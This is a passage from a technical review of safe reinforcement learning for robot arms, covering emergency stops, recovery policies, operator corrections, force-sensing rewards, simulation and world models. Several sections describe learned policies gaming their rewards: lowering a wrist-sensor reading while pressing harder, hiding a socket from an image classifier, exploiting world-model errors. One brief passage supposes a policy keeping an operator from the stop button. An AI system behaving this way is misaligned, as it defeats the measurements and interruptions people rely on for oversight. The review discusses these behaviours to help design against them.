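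Ending the attempt with no further reward avoids this distortion, and nobody has to choose the size of a penalty. But it discourages stops only if continuing would have earned the policy a net positive reward. For example, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step. A failed attempt of 200 steps then totals −10, while one that ends in a stop after 20 steps totals only −1. A policy that rarely succeeds would therefore do better by triggering the stop early. The program can remove this incentive by also applying the step penalty for the 180 skipped steps.

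A penalty discourages the sideways push more strongly, but the policy learns from it only that the push was a mistake. The correction also gives the policy a movement that works, though it takes an operator's time.

### Time limits and false stops

A stop should count against a movement only if the movement was dangerous. A time limit can end an attempt that is going well. Many learning programs estimate the reward still to come from each situation, called V. If a twenty-second limit ends an attempt when a plug's pins are halfway into the socket, V might be 0.9. With a discount factor, γ, of 0.99, the program should credit the last step with 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, as if the attempt had continued. If it records the timeout as a dangerous stop, the credit is zero, and the policy learns that a half-inserted plug is worthless.

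False stops can teach the policy to hurry. If noise in the wrist sensor has a 0.5% chance of stopping the arm at each step, only 37% of attempts reach step 200. Ending the stopped attempts with no further reward has the same effect as multiplying the discount factor γ by 0.995. Later rewards then count for less, so the policy learns to move faster, and real collisions become more forceful. It is better to treat a confirmed false stop like a time limit, keeping the steps before it and estimating the rewards that would have followed.

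The program can make these distinctions only if the record includes the cause of each stop. The safety controller should report which input triggered the stop and what the sensor measured, and someone should check a sample of the stops. If the cause remains unclear, it is safer to record the stop as dangerous. This may make the robot needlessly cautious, but recording a dangerous movement as harmless leaves it uncorrected.

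### The e-stop decision process

In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) analysed how learning is affected when a stop ends an attempt with no further reward. They use "e-stop" for both a person's red button and an automatic trigger. They reason that a competent demonstrator visits only a small share of possible situations, so a learner can save time by staying within those situations.

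They describe the task as a decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. S is the set of all states, and Ŝ is the smaller set in which the stop leaves the robot alone. The e-stop changes the process as follows:

- If an action leads to a state in Ŝ, the probability and the reward stay the same.
- If it leads to any other state, the attempt moves to a final state and earns nothing more.

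Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can run on the modified process. In practice, the programmer changes existing software to end an attempt whenever the robot leaves Ŝ.

The learner benefits because it has fewer states to explore. Ainsworth and colleagues cite a bound of √(H|S||A|T) + H²|S|²|A| on the reward an algorithm loses while learning. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an attempt, and T is the total number of steps in training. Halving the number of states cuts the first term by 29% and the second by 75%.

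The price is that the best policy within Ŝ may be worse than the demonstrator. Let h(s) be the probability that the demonstrator visits state s at least once in an attempt. If each step earns between 0 and 1, then

J(π_e) − J(π̂*) ≤ H Σ h(s),

where the sum covers the states outside Ŝ, π_e is the demonstrator's policy and π̂* is the best policy in the modified process.

In the proof, a demonstrator working under the e-stop would lose reward only in attempts that leave Ŝ. The probability of leaving is at most the sum of h(s), and each such attempt loses at most H. The best policy under the e-stop does at least as well as the demonstrator would. Removing the e-stop afterwards cannot reduce that policy's reward, because no reward is negative.

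With 200 steps and a total visit probability of 0.01, the loss is at most 200 × 0.01 = 2 reward units, out of a possible 200. For a plug task with a single reward of 1 at the end, a limit of 2 guarantees nothing. In that case, the same proof limits the average loss to 0.01, because an attempt that leaves Ŝ can lose at most 1. The bound can also be too high because it counts each excluded state separately. If the demonstrator leaves Ŝ in 1% of attempts and passes through ten excluded states each time, the total visit probability is 0.1 and the bound rises to 20.

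A program can estimate h(s) from recordings of the demonstrator. It needs only the states, not the commands, so video may be enough. Ainsworth and colleagues give a guarantee for this estimate, but it is very loose. For a problem with just 16 states, the guarantee requires about 7.4 million demonstrations to keep the additional error in the sum under 0.01 with 95% confidence. In their experiment, as few as ten gave very good results.

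All the experiments were simulated. In a grid world where the character often slips sideways, putting e-stops on the half of the states the demonstrator was least likely to visit greatly sped up two standard learning algorithms but slightly lowered the final reward. In a balancing task, learners without e-stops began by spinning the pendulum as fast as they could, while those with e-stops soon learned to keep the speed reasonable. A running robot often got stuck flipping over and scooting along the ground. E-stops ruled out that posture, and the robot learned to run faster than without them.

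The speed-up leaves out important earlier training. For the pendulum and the running robot, Ainsworth and colleagues first trained several policies without e-stops and took the limits from the best one. On a real arm, a person's demonstrations could supply the limits instead. A real stop also takes time and requires a reset, whereas a simulated one takes effect at once and adds no overhead.

If Ŝ is too small, it excludes states that the robot has to pass through to reach the goal. Ŝ also doesn't prevent the robot from waiting at the starting position for the whole attempt, because the demonstrator always visits that position. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using a different set for each moment of the attempt, or limiting how often the robot may visit each state. The most important limitation is that Ŝ contains familiar states, which aren't necessarily safe. A trigger based on Ŝ could stop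 the arm for a harmless new movement and, unless the state includes the position of a person's hand, let a familiar movement continue when the hand is in the way.

### Why a recovery policy biases learning

A recovery policy takes over when the robot is near danger and returns it to a safe state, so the attempt can continue. This makes learning harder because the data comes from two controllers, only one of which is learning.

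Many algorithms make an action more likely if it led to more reward than predicted. Suppose a walking robot tilts forward and its policy commands another forward step, which would make it fall. The recovery policy steps back instead, and the robot goes on to collect a reward of 50, when the prediction was 30. If the program stores the forward step, it credits that step with the extra 20 and makes it more likely. Storing the backward step as the policy's own choice also makes the update wrong, because the policy might almost never have chosen it.

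The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each step by the probability of the action under the learning policy divided by its probability under the controller that took it. Many recovery policies always choose the same action in the same state, so with continuous commands they have no probability density to divide by, and the ratio is undefined.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, leave the recovery steps out of this part of the calculation. Their formula for the direction in which to adjust the policy is

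∇J_mix = E[ r(τ) Σₜ 1(sₜ ∈ R) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

J_mix is the average reward of the robot with both controllers, r(τ) is the total reward of an attempt, and R is the region where the learning policy controls the robot. The factor 1(sₜ ∈ R) is 1 inside R and 0 outside it. The formula is correct because the probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of the learning policy's choices, the recovery policy's choices and the physical outcomes. Training changes only the learning policy, so only its choices contribute to the gradient.

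If the recovery policy controls 20 of 200 steps, the sum has 180 terms, but the total reward still includes everything that happened during and after the rescue. In training, recovery steps earn no task reward, so a policy that needs constant rescuing scores poorly.

The proof requires that the state alone determines when the recovery policy takes over. It does not cover a safety filter that reacts to the learned policy's proposed command, because training then changes how often the filter steps in. The formula is also correct only for the two controllers together, so the learned policy may still rely on the recovery policy.

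Leaving out the recovery steps removes the bias, but the policy then learns little about what to do outside the safe region. SafeExplorer therefore also trains the policy to imitate the recovery actions, but only from successful rescues. The safe region starts small and grows during training.

### Fewer falls in simulation, and earlier tests on a real robot

Daneshmand and colleagues compared SafeExplorer with standard PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on three simulated robots. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running model, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a model of a Unitree robot dog. The fall figures are averages over ten training runs.

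| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction if the recovery policy's own training falls count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15.3 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The headline reductions of 255, 43 and 21 times hold only if a recovery policy already exists. Training one involved 168 falls for HalfCheetah, 17,723 for Ant and 5,469 for Go1, and the last column counts all of them against a single training run. A laboratory that used the same recovery policy for many runs would come closer to the headline figures. It could also train the recovery policy in simulation or in a rig where falls do little damage.

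Even the reduced numbers of falls would be high for a real robot. The Go1 fell 830 times in training that corresponds to about 44 hours of robot time, or about once every three minutes. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched off the recovery policy after training, the simulated Go1 fell in 39% of its test episodes, which lasted at most ten seconds. They therefore treat the recovery policy as a permanent part of the robot.

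Selective imitation mattered most for Ant, whose recovery policy failed in 8.7% of its interventions. The complete method reached the chosen reward threshold in all ten runs, while versions without selective imitation reached it in at most two. A poor recovery policy can cause more falls than having none. On a fourth simulated robot, Walker2D, a recovery policy that saved the robot in 97% of situations where it would otherwise have fallen cut the falls from 37,954 to 9,634. Policies that saved it in 72% and 58% of those situations raised the falls to 120,080 and 115,608, about three times as many as with no recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring this percentage before training starts, which takes little effort and could prevent a very bad run.

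Google researchers had tested a similar arrangement on hardware several years earlier. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, used a model of the robot's motion to decide when a recovery policy should take over and when it could hand control back. Their four-legged robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes of operation. The robots and tasks were too different to compare the results directly with SafeExplorer's, but the Google work has the advantage of hardware evidence.

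SafeExplorer also had far fewer falls than a version of the Google method that Daneshmand and colleagues built for comparison. That version kept the penalty for needing a rescue but replaced the model-based switch with SafeExplorer's own trigger, so the result is weak evidence about the complete Google system. Daneshmand and colleagues state that complete safety requires hardware safety mechanisms, human supervision, emergency stops and formal validation, and that SafeExplorer replaces none of these.

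### Learning from a person's corrections

A person can take the place of the recovery policy. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator watches the robot and takes over with a 3D mouse when the policy gets stuck or heads for a situation it cannot recover from. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves.

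The program keeps a demonstration store and a practice store. The demonstration store begins with 20 to 30 successful demonstrations, and the practice store collects what the robot does during training. Corrections go into both stores, but the policy's own movements go only into the practice store. Each training batch takes half its steps from each store. If the demonstration store holds 3,000 steps and the practice store holds 30,000, the program uses a corrected step eleven times as often as one of the policy's own steps. The reward comes from an image classifier that detects whether the task is complete.

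Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning on the same amount of human data. Some of their results on real arms were:

| Task | Training time | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL | Duration: imitation | Duration: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
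| Fitting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

The other tasks also took between 1 and 2.5 hours. After the robot assembled a motherboard, the computer started up, which suggests that the training had not ruined the delicate parts. In tasks involving contact, the arms used the force-limiting controller from *SERL*.

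Luo and colleagues warn against long corrections that repeatedly end in success, because they make the program overestimate how good the earlier situations were, especially at the start of training. The problem resembles the bias from a recovery policy, because the program's estimates may include successes that only the operator could have achieved. Short, specific corrections worked better, with the robot exploring by itself in between.

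The perfect scores also depend on the set-up. Zhao and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on tasks where objects could move up to 30 centimetres along each axis and the gripper could rotate freely. It closed a bin in 93% of trials, pushed a T-shaped block into place in 27%, and never hung a decorative knot on a hook. The exact percentages are uncertain because each comes from 15 trials and the team was comparing HIL-SERL with its own method, but the drop is large enough to matter to anyone planning a less restricted task.

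### Corrections that are not always right

Operators make mistakes, particularly where a task requires precision. SiLRI, a method from Zhao and colleagues, estimates how reliable the operators' corrections are from how much they vary in similar situations. For example, people may pick up a knot in much the same way each time but hesitate and vary when they hang it on a hook. SiLRI imitates them closely where they are consistent and relies more on reinforcement learning elsewhere.

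The program fits a model to the corrections that gives the average human action β(s) in each state and its typical spread σ(s). The policy's action π(s) may differ from the average by a margin that grows with the spread:

|π(s) − β(s)|² ≤ 6σ(s) + 0.1.

If the spread is 0.01, the margin is 0.16, and if the spread is 0.2, the margin is 1.3. A learned weight λ(s) rises in states where the policy exceeds the margin and falls where it stays within it. Training then minimises

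[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)|π(s) − β(s)|² ] / (1 + λ(s)),

where Q estimates the future reward. When λ is 4, imitation has 80% of the weight and reward has 20%. When λ is zero, only the reward counts.

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two types of real robot arm. It reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the knot task, it settled at 100% success after an hour. HG-DAgger, which only imitates demonstrations and corrections, dropped to 40% on that task as flawed corrections accumulated. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished without help.

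One experiment compared SiLRI with HG-DAgger using a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average to push the T-shaped block into place, and an unskilled one, who needed 125. Near the end of an hour's training, SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time. HG-DAgger averaged 63%, with much larger differences between the operators. This is encouraging, but it comes from only one training run per operator for each method.

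The method's central assumption can also fail. An operator may make the same mistake every time, such as always approaching from a side where the gripper hides the socket, and SiLRI would treat that mistake as reliable. People may also vary because several movements work equally well. If some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, averaging their paths leads to a collision, although the larger margin gives the policy room to avoid it.

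Zhao and colleagues found that the policy became dependent on help when operators stepped in at every small error, so they gave operators written rules on when to intervene. Those rules can allow harmless mistakes, but an operator should not delay a stop to give the robot a chance to learn.

### Rewards and predictions based on contact

Instead of waiting for a stop, the program can include the measured force in the reward at every step. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, used learning algorithms from the 2010s to train a UR5e arm to push a wooden block to a target. The reward at each step was

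r = r_goal − 0.2 × [force ≥ 50 N] + 0.2 × [touch ≥ 0.1 N].

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if it is false. r_goal is 0 when the block is at the target and −1 otherwise. The policy also received both contact signals as inputs, and the program added to each command a term proportional to the measured force. A separate monitor stopped the arm if the torque in a joint became too high.

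In simulation, policies trained without these signals learned to flick or roll the block to the target. These methods tend to fail on a real table if the friction differs slightly. The touch reward drew the gripper to the block, which helped mainly at the start of training. The force penalty improved the final success rate by discouraging hard contact. Lin and colleagues then moved the policies to the real arm without retraining and counted any collision as a failure. The success rate was much lower on the real arm than in simulation, but force sensing improved both. Each of the four versions had only ten real tests, so small differences between them could easily be due to chance.

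A contact signal can also train the robot to predict harm before it touches anything. In the EPFL experiment with cubes on a mock stove, the signal that triggered the reflex was also used to label the camera images. An object-detection network trained on these images learned to predict whether a cube was likely to be hot. The researchers then mapped where in the scene the network predicted heat, using a process they compared to thought experiments.

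This provides the association between sight and outcome that an untrained policy lacks. However, the robot receives labels only for objects it touches, so if it wrongly classes a cold cube as hot and then avoids it, no new signal corrects the error. Occasional slow, gentle touches under the reflex's protection would keep the labels up to date, though this is reasonable for a cube and not for a hand.

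### When a penalty is too large

If the penalty for a dangerous stop is too large, the robot learns to avoid the task. Suppose an early attempt to insert the plug succeeds 30% of the time, for a reward of 1, and ends in a dangerous stop 20% of the time, for a penalty of c. The average reward is 0.3 − 0.2c, which is negative if c is more than 1.5. With c at 10, an attempt averages −1.7, while holding the plug still above the socket earns 0. A robot that learns to hold still never gets the practice that might raise its success rate to 90% and lower its stop rate to 2%, when an attempt would average 0.7 even with the same penalty.

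The right penalty size depends on the task, and a larger penalty is not always worse. Daneshmand and colleagues tripled the penalty for needing a rescue in their version of the Google method. On the simulated Go1, average falls dropped from 4,573 to 2,314 and the reward rose from 1,977 to 2,513. Demonstrations also help because they raise the early success rate. The developer can also start with a small penalty and increase it later. Since the safety controller already limits the harm, the penalty does not have to be large enough to prevent every dangerous movement.

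The training objective can include a limit on falls instead of a penalty for them, but the limit is a goal for the algorithm and does not physically restrain the robot. Daneshmand and colleagues also tested CPO, an algorithm that maximises reward while trying to keep a chosen quantity, here falls, below a set limit. They allowed one fall in every 20 episodes, but with CPO, Go1 ended up falling in about 19 of every 20, and it fell more than twice as often during training as with standard PPO.

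In principle, a policy could also learn to prevent the stop itself, for example by keeping the operator away from the button. Orseau and Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that, under certain conditions, some learning algorithms can be interrupted repeatedly without learning to avoid or seek interruptions.

### When the reading is not the harm

A reward can only use what a sensor measures, so the policy may learn to improve the reading without reducing the harm. In the reward that Lin and colleagues used, pressing with 49 newtons brings no penalty, and pressing with 500 newtons brings no larger a penalty than pressing with 50. The reward also subtracts 1 for each step before the block reaches the target, so a policy that finishes one step sooner by pressing too hard for four steps gains 1 and loses only 0.8. The separate monitor on the joints limits how hard the arm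 can press, but pressing too hard to save time can still increase the reward.

The sensor's position also affects what the robot learns. If the penalty depends on the wrist sensor, bracing the forearm against the bench or a person may lower the reading while producing a larger force elsewhere. Random exploration and a higher reward are enough for the policy to learn such a movement, without any understanding of the sensor.

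Image-based rewards have a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues note that a classifier with 95% precision before the policy starts training can still make many mistakes during training. If the gripper hides the socket and the classifier labels the image as a seated plug, the policy will learn to hide the socket. In their system, operators corrected wrong labels during training, and the program retrained the classifier on the corrections.

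Continuous penalties that rise steeply with force would close some of these gaps, as would sensors on more parts of the arm. A developer can look for the rest by measuring harmful force with an instrument that isn't used to calculate the reward, such as a force plate under the socket. If the wrist readings fall during training but the plate readings do not, the policy has learned to avoid the penalty without reducing the force on the socket.

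## Training environments built for learning

A designed environment is a simulator or physical workspace in which the developer chooses the objects, surroundings and instruments for training. A force plate can go under the socket, for example, only because the developer chose the bench, the socket and the instruments. Designing such an environment is worthwhile because attempts on a real robot use up time, equipment and human effort, and a failure can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe these problems in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots.

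### What the designer controls

The table shows the main choices for the arm with the plug. The values are illustrative.

| Choice | On the plug arm | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A cheap socket in a mount that gives way at 60 newtons | A cracked socket changes the task halfway through training |
| Starting states | The plug starts 5 centimetres above the socket, shifted by up to 2 centimetres and turned by up to 10 degrees | The policy learns a single approach |
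| Sensor calibration | The arm touches a fixed block every hour and compares its readings with known values | A camera that turns by half a degree misplaces a socket 60 centimetres away by 5 millimetres |
| Success check | A low-voltage circuit closes when both pins are fully in | An image classifier rewards a gripper that hides the socket |
| Reset | The arm pulls the plug out and straightens it in a fixed holder | A plug that slips in the gripper spoils every later attempt |
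| Access by people | Opening the door in the screen triggers a protective stop | Someone reaches in between episodes |
| Worst outcome | The socket has no mains power, and no gap near the arm can trap a hand | A single bad movement causes an injury or a fire |

Small errors in the success check matter most early in training, when real successes are rare. Suppose the policy seats the plug in 5% of attempts, and the check accepts all of these but also 2% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the program rewards 50 real successes and 19 failures, so about 28% of the rewards are wrong. The electrical circuit is better than a camera here because the robot cannot close the circuit by blocking the view of the socket. The circuit can still miss damage, since a cracked socket may still conduct.

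Resets determine how much of a person's time the training takes. If someone needs 15 seconds to pull out the plug and put it back in the gripper, 10,000 episodes take almost 42 hours of resetting, and the person has to reach into the arm's workspace each time. An automatic reset saves this labour and removes most of the occasions when the arm could hit someone.

To find the worst outcome, the designer can assume that the policy sends the most harmful command the lower limits allow, however unlikely that is. If that command would drive the plug into a live socket at an angle, disconnecting the socket is more reliable than training the policy to avoid the angle.

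### Practising in simulation

A physics simulator is a program that stores the position, speed, mass and friction of each object and calculates how they change, typically hundreds or thousands of times per simulated second. Resetting the simulation only requires copying back the starting numbers, and a socket broken in simulation doesn't need to be replaced.

The program can also run many copies of the arm at once. A computer that can run 1,000 simulated arms at normal speed finishes 10,000 twenty-second episodes in 200 seconds, while one real arm would need 56 hours. At twenty seconds each, the roughly 100,000 simulated episodes of the Soma-cube project would have taken a real arm 23 days.

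Simulation also provides measurements that would otherwise be dangerous or impossible to collect. The program calculates the force on every simulated surface, so training can penalise a hard blow to a simulated hand, as it did in *ContactRL*.

Nobody knows the friction in a real socket exactly, so developers often vary the physics from one episode to the next. If ξ stands for a set of physical values such as friction, mass and delay, the training program looks for the policy π with the highest value of

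E[J(π, ξ)],

where J is the expected total reward under those values and E is the average over the range from which the program draws them.

Suppose the contacts in the socket grip the pins with a total force of 100 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the plug needs a push of 40 newtons. A policy trained only at this coefficient may learn to push with 42 newtons, which leaves the plug stuck if the real coefficient is 0.45. If the coefficient varies between 0.2 and 0.6 in training, the required push varies between 20 and 60 newtons, and the policy has to learn to increase its force until the plug moves.

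This example also shows why the simulator should include the safety limits. If the real arm stops at 50 newtons along the plug's axis but the simulated one does not, the policy may learn to push with 60 newtons and then trigger a stop on the real arm whenever a socket is stiff. Wide ranges may also make the policy slower than one trained for the actual socket, because it must work with every value.

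### Errors that remain on the real arm

Randomising a simulator's physics varies only the effects that the simulator models. If the simulator treats the pins as rigid, changing the friction will not reproduce a pin that bends. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) attributes many failures on real robots to combined errors in how simulators model contact, motor behaviour, delay and sensing, which a policy can learn to rely on during simulated practice.

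Contact is hard to simulate because forces change faster than many simulators update. With a time step of 2 milliseconds, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 1 millimetre between updates. Against a surface with the stiffness of the back of a hand, 75 newtons per millimetre, the force can jump from zero to 75 newtons in one step. The force on a free hand peaks after about 4 milliseconds, or two steps, so such a simulator estimates the peak poorly. Some simulators soften the contact to keep the calculation stable, which makes impacts look gentler than they are.

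An unmodelled delay can also turn a gentle movement into a hard push. Suppose the real arm takes 50 milliseconds longer than the simulated one to react to contact, while its target moves forward at 0.25 metres per second. The target moves an extra 12.5 millimetres past the surface of the socket plate. With a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre and no force limit, that adds about 63 newtons to the contact force.

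Sensing errors are harder to list in advance. A simulated camera usually has no fingerprints on its lens, and a simulated wrist sensor may have no cable pulling on it. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact uncertain. A policy trained on exact simulated values therefore needs training with the noisy, incomplete readings the real arm will have.

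### Why a simulated policy still needs a wired stop

Finishing the policy's exploration in simulation somewhat weakens the case for equipping the real arm with hardware safeguards for learning, because the arm then never carries out the arbitrary commands of an untrained network. If simulation reduces dangerous commands from one episode in 100 to one in 10,000, the stop has to act a hundred times less often.

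But it still has to act, and the robot must stop in just as short a distance for the dangerous commands that remain. Many policies trained in simulation also need more practice on the real machine, as the air-hockey policy did, so some exploration still happens on a physical arm.

Training in simulation is a good reason to expect fewer stops, but it cannot replace the circuit that removes power. After 10,000 simulated episodes without a collision, a developer can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 0.03% per episode, but only in that simulator. If the simulator contains no technicians, the result is not evidence of how the policy behaves around them. The simulator may also leave out faults such as a worn brake, a frozen control program or a loose connector, and more simulated practice would not repair any of them.

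### Physical cells that reset themselves

A physical training cell has real friction and contact, but it lacks a simulator's automatic resets and perfect measurements. Google's *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) solved both problems for a simple task, picking objects out of a bin. After each attempt, the robot dropped whatever it was holding back into the bin, and the program compared images from before and after the drop. If a new object appeared in the second image, the grasp had succeeded. The drop also reset the bin for the next attempt. Seven robots made about 580,000 attempts this way.

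Plug insertion is less convenient to repeat, because a successful attempt leaves the plug in the socket. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, used a more general approach, in which learned image models judged success and policies for other tasks moved the objects back. On the plug arm, one policy inserted the plug and another pulled it out, so each created the starting state for the other.

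Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, built such a loop for inserting a small graphics card into a computer's motherboard. Two robot arms put the card into one slot, moved it to another, pressed it in firmly, and then unplugged it and returned it to the table. The system moved to the next stage when a learned classifier detected success. After up to eight hours of training per stage, it ran for at least an hour without help, recovering when individual attempts failed.

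The method keeps exploration close to what the robot can already do. A vision-language-action model proposes a command a_b, and a small learned policy adds a correction a_δ:

a = a_b + a_δ, with each part of a_δ between −ξ and ξ.

Here ξ, a number between 0 and 1, limits the correction to a fraction of a full command. If a full command moves the tool 10 millimetres and ξ is 0.2, the correction can shift it by at most 2 millimetres in each direction. This limit makes early training less erratic, but it does not replace a force limit, because the large model's own command may be dangerous. Xiao and colleagues list data collection under safety constraints as future work.

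A cell that generates its own tasks needs a way to reject bad ones. In *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), also from Google DeepMind, a language model proposed tasks for a fleet of robots, and a further check compared the tasks with written rules. The rules excluded, for example, tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped when the force on a joint passed a threshold, and a supervisor with a physical switch kept them in sight.

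A later test of a similar check suggests that those additional safeguards were sensible. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a set of matched safe and dangerous robot tasks, used a vision-language model to judge whether a planned action could cause harm. The model caught every electrical and fire hazard in the test but none of the hazards to property, and allowed a robot to throw valuables in the bin. It also blocked a third of the harmless tasks in the fire category. Each answer took about three seconds on average, which is acceptable when choosing the next task but far too slow for stopping an arm.

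### Unattended practice in PlayWorld

Yin and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a system that collected data without supervision for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight. At the start of each episode, a vision-language model proposed a task, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, based on what was on the table, and a vision-language-action model attempted it. The wording of the instructions varied by design, because unfamiliar verbs or descriptions made the robot behave differently, which produced more kinds of contact.

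A software safety filter kept the arm within a conservative workspace and limited each joint to prevent drastic movements. The vision-language model also checked whether an object was drifting out of reach. If so, the next instruction was to move that object back towards the centre of the table. This reset needs no fixed starting position because the next task can start from any arrangement within reach.

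The choice of objects probably made unattended operation safer than the filter alone would have. The main experiments used a bowl, a carrot, a toy polar bear, two blocks and a towel, so a dropped object could do little damage. If an arm practised overnight with more hazardous objects, such as a live socket or a glass, the protective stops would have to work with nobody nearby, and the access controls would have to detect a cleaner who opens the door.

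The data was used to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after a given series of commands. It works as a simulator, but it is trained on recordings instead of built from equations. Yin and colleagues tested such models on more than 500 clips of real robots and measured how much the predicted images differed from the real ones.

| Training data | Successful task | Missed grasp | Sliding object | Collision |
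|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours of human demonstrations | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| 6 hours of robot play | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.074 |
| 30 hours of robot play | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.076 |
| 30 hours, introducing rarer events gradually | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.072 |

Compared with the same amount of data from human demonstrations, robot play improved the prediction of missed grasps by 18% and of collisions by 14%, but of successful tasks by only 2%. This is probably because human demonstrations contain few failures. Models trained on them often predicted success for attempts that had failed in reality. But with five times as much play data, the collision error was slightly higher until the training program introduced rare events gradually.

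The play data also made the world model useful for judging and improving policies. Across 18 policies, its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. Policies that practised inside it improved their real success rates by up to 65%, but this result covers two tasks, with 20 real trials for each version of a policy.

Practising too long in the model made policies worse, because they learned to exploit its errors. If the model wrongly predicts that a towel sticks to the side of the gripper, the policy can earn a reward for a movement that achieves nothing in reality. Models trained on human demonstrations had this problem too, and practising in them sometimes lowered the real-world success rate. Yin and colleagues suggest testing the policy in real trials and stopping when its performance declines.

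### Predicting contact before it happens

A training program can also use a world model to predict a collision before any robot moves. *SafeDojo* (2026) presents such a method for vision-language-action models that must work around obstacles.

The policy proposes a series of eight commands. A small network uses these commands and the world model's current internal description of the scene to predict the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the eight steps. The world model then generates the eight images, and a classifier scores them for progress on the task. The process repeats from the last image until the imagined attempt is complete.

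The program averages the 16 highest contact probabilities in an attempt to get its cost c. Using the highest values prevents a brief collision from disappearing in a long, otherwise safe movement. It then compares 16 attempts at the same task and scores each one by

A = A_r − ηA_c,

where A_r is how far its task reward lies above the group's average and A_c is how far its cost does, both in units of the group's spread. The weight η changes after each round:

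η ← max(0, η + 0.05(c̄ − 0.2)),

where c̄ is the average cost of the group. If c̄ is 0.5, η rises by 0.015, and contact counts slightly more in the next round. If c̄ is 0.1, η falls by 0.005. These steps are small and training lasted only 20 to 100 rounds, so the starting value mattered. On one simulated task, the success rate without contact was 38% when η started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

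The developers tested the finished policies on real Franka arms with a box in the way. They ran ten trials of each of five tasks, including putting bread in a toaster and stacking blocks.

| Training method | Task completed | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of collision-free demonstrations | 20% | 10% |
| The same, with a barrier-function filter | 18% | 16% |
| Reinforcement learning with a collision cost, without a world model | 40% | 36% |
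| World model without a collision cost (the better of two) | 66% | 22% |
| *SafeDojo* | 76% | 70% |

The two methods in the last rows both practised in a world model, but the one without a collision cost touched the box in two-thirds of its successful trials. Predicting contact therefore seems to have helped considerably, though the size of the advantage is less certain. The method with the collision cost beat the best alternative in contact-free success by 34 percentage points on the real arms, but in simulation it led by 8 points with one arrangement of obstacles and almost nothing with another. With 50 real trials, a measured rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 56 to 81%.

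These results also suggest that training in simulation does not remove the need for hardware protection. Although the policy never had to explore on a real arm, it touched the box in 3 of its 38 successful trials and possibly in some of the 12 failed ones. The predictor shapes the policy during training but does not block commands on the real arm afterwards. The developers recommend adding monitoring and human oversight.

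The real recordings contained only collision-free demonstrations, and all the collision examples came from a conventional simulator, so the contact predictor has the simulator's errors about what a collision looks like. Prediction errors also build up because the world model bases each prediction on its own earlier images. If every series of eight commands shifted the imagined box by 1 millimetre in the same direction, the box would be 2 centimetres out of place after 20 series.

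In simulated tests on long tasks, the predictor gave a harmless step a higher contact probability than a real contact in about 9% of comparisons. It also classifies contact only as present or absent, so brushing against the box counts the same as knocking it over. This would be a serious limitation for the arm with the plug, because the developer needs to know how hard the plug presses as well as whether it touches.

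### Harmless stand-ins for real hazards

Training or testing must include some dangerous situations, because a robot that has never encountered them may handle them badly. Hazard substitution replaces the dangerous object with one that the robot perceives as similar but that cannot cause the same harm. Chen and colleagues used this approach with a real Franka arm to test whether a vision-language-action model would carry out dangerous instructions.

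The model trained only on harmless tasks and was then given instructions that required similar movements but would be dangerous with real objects. A second version also trained on an equal number of examples in which the arm approached the hazard and then returned to its resting position. Each figure in the table comes from 100 trials.

| Dangerous instruction | Stand-in | Completed after harmless training only | Completed after refusal training |
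|---|---|---|---|
| Hand a dangerous object to a baby | Soft mannequin | 82% | 0% |
| Insert a utensil into a power strip | Strip disconnected from the mains | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette unsafely | Unlit cigarette | 33% | 0% |

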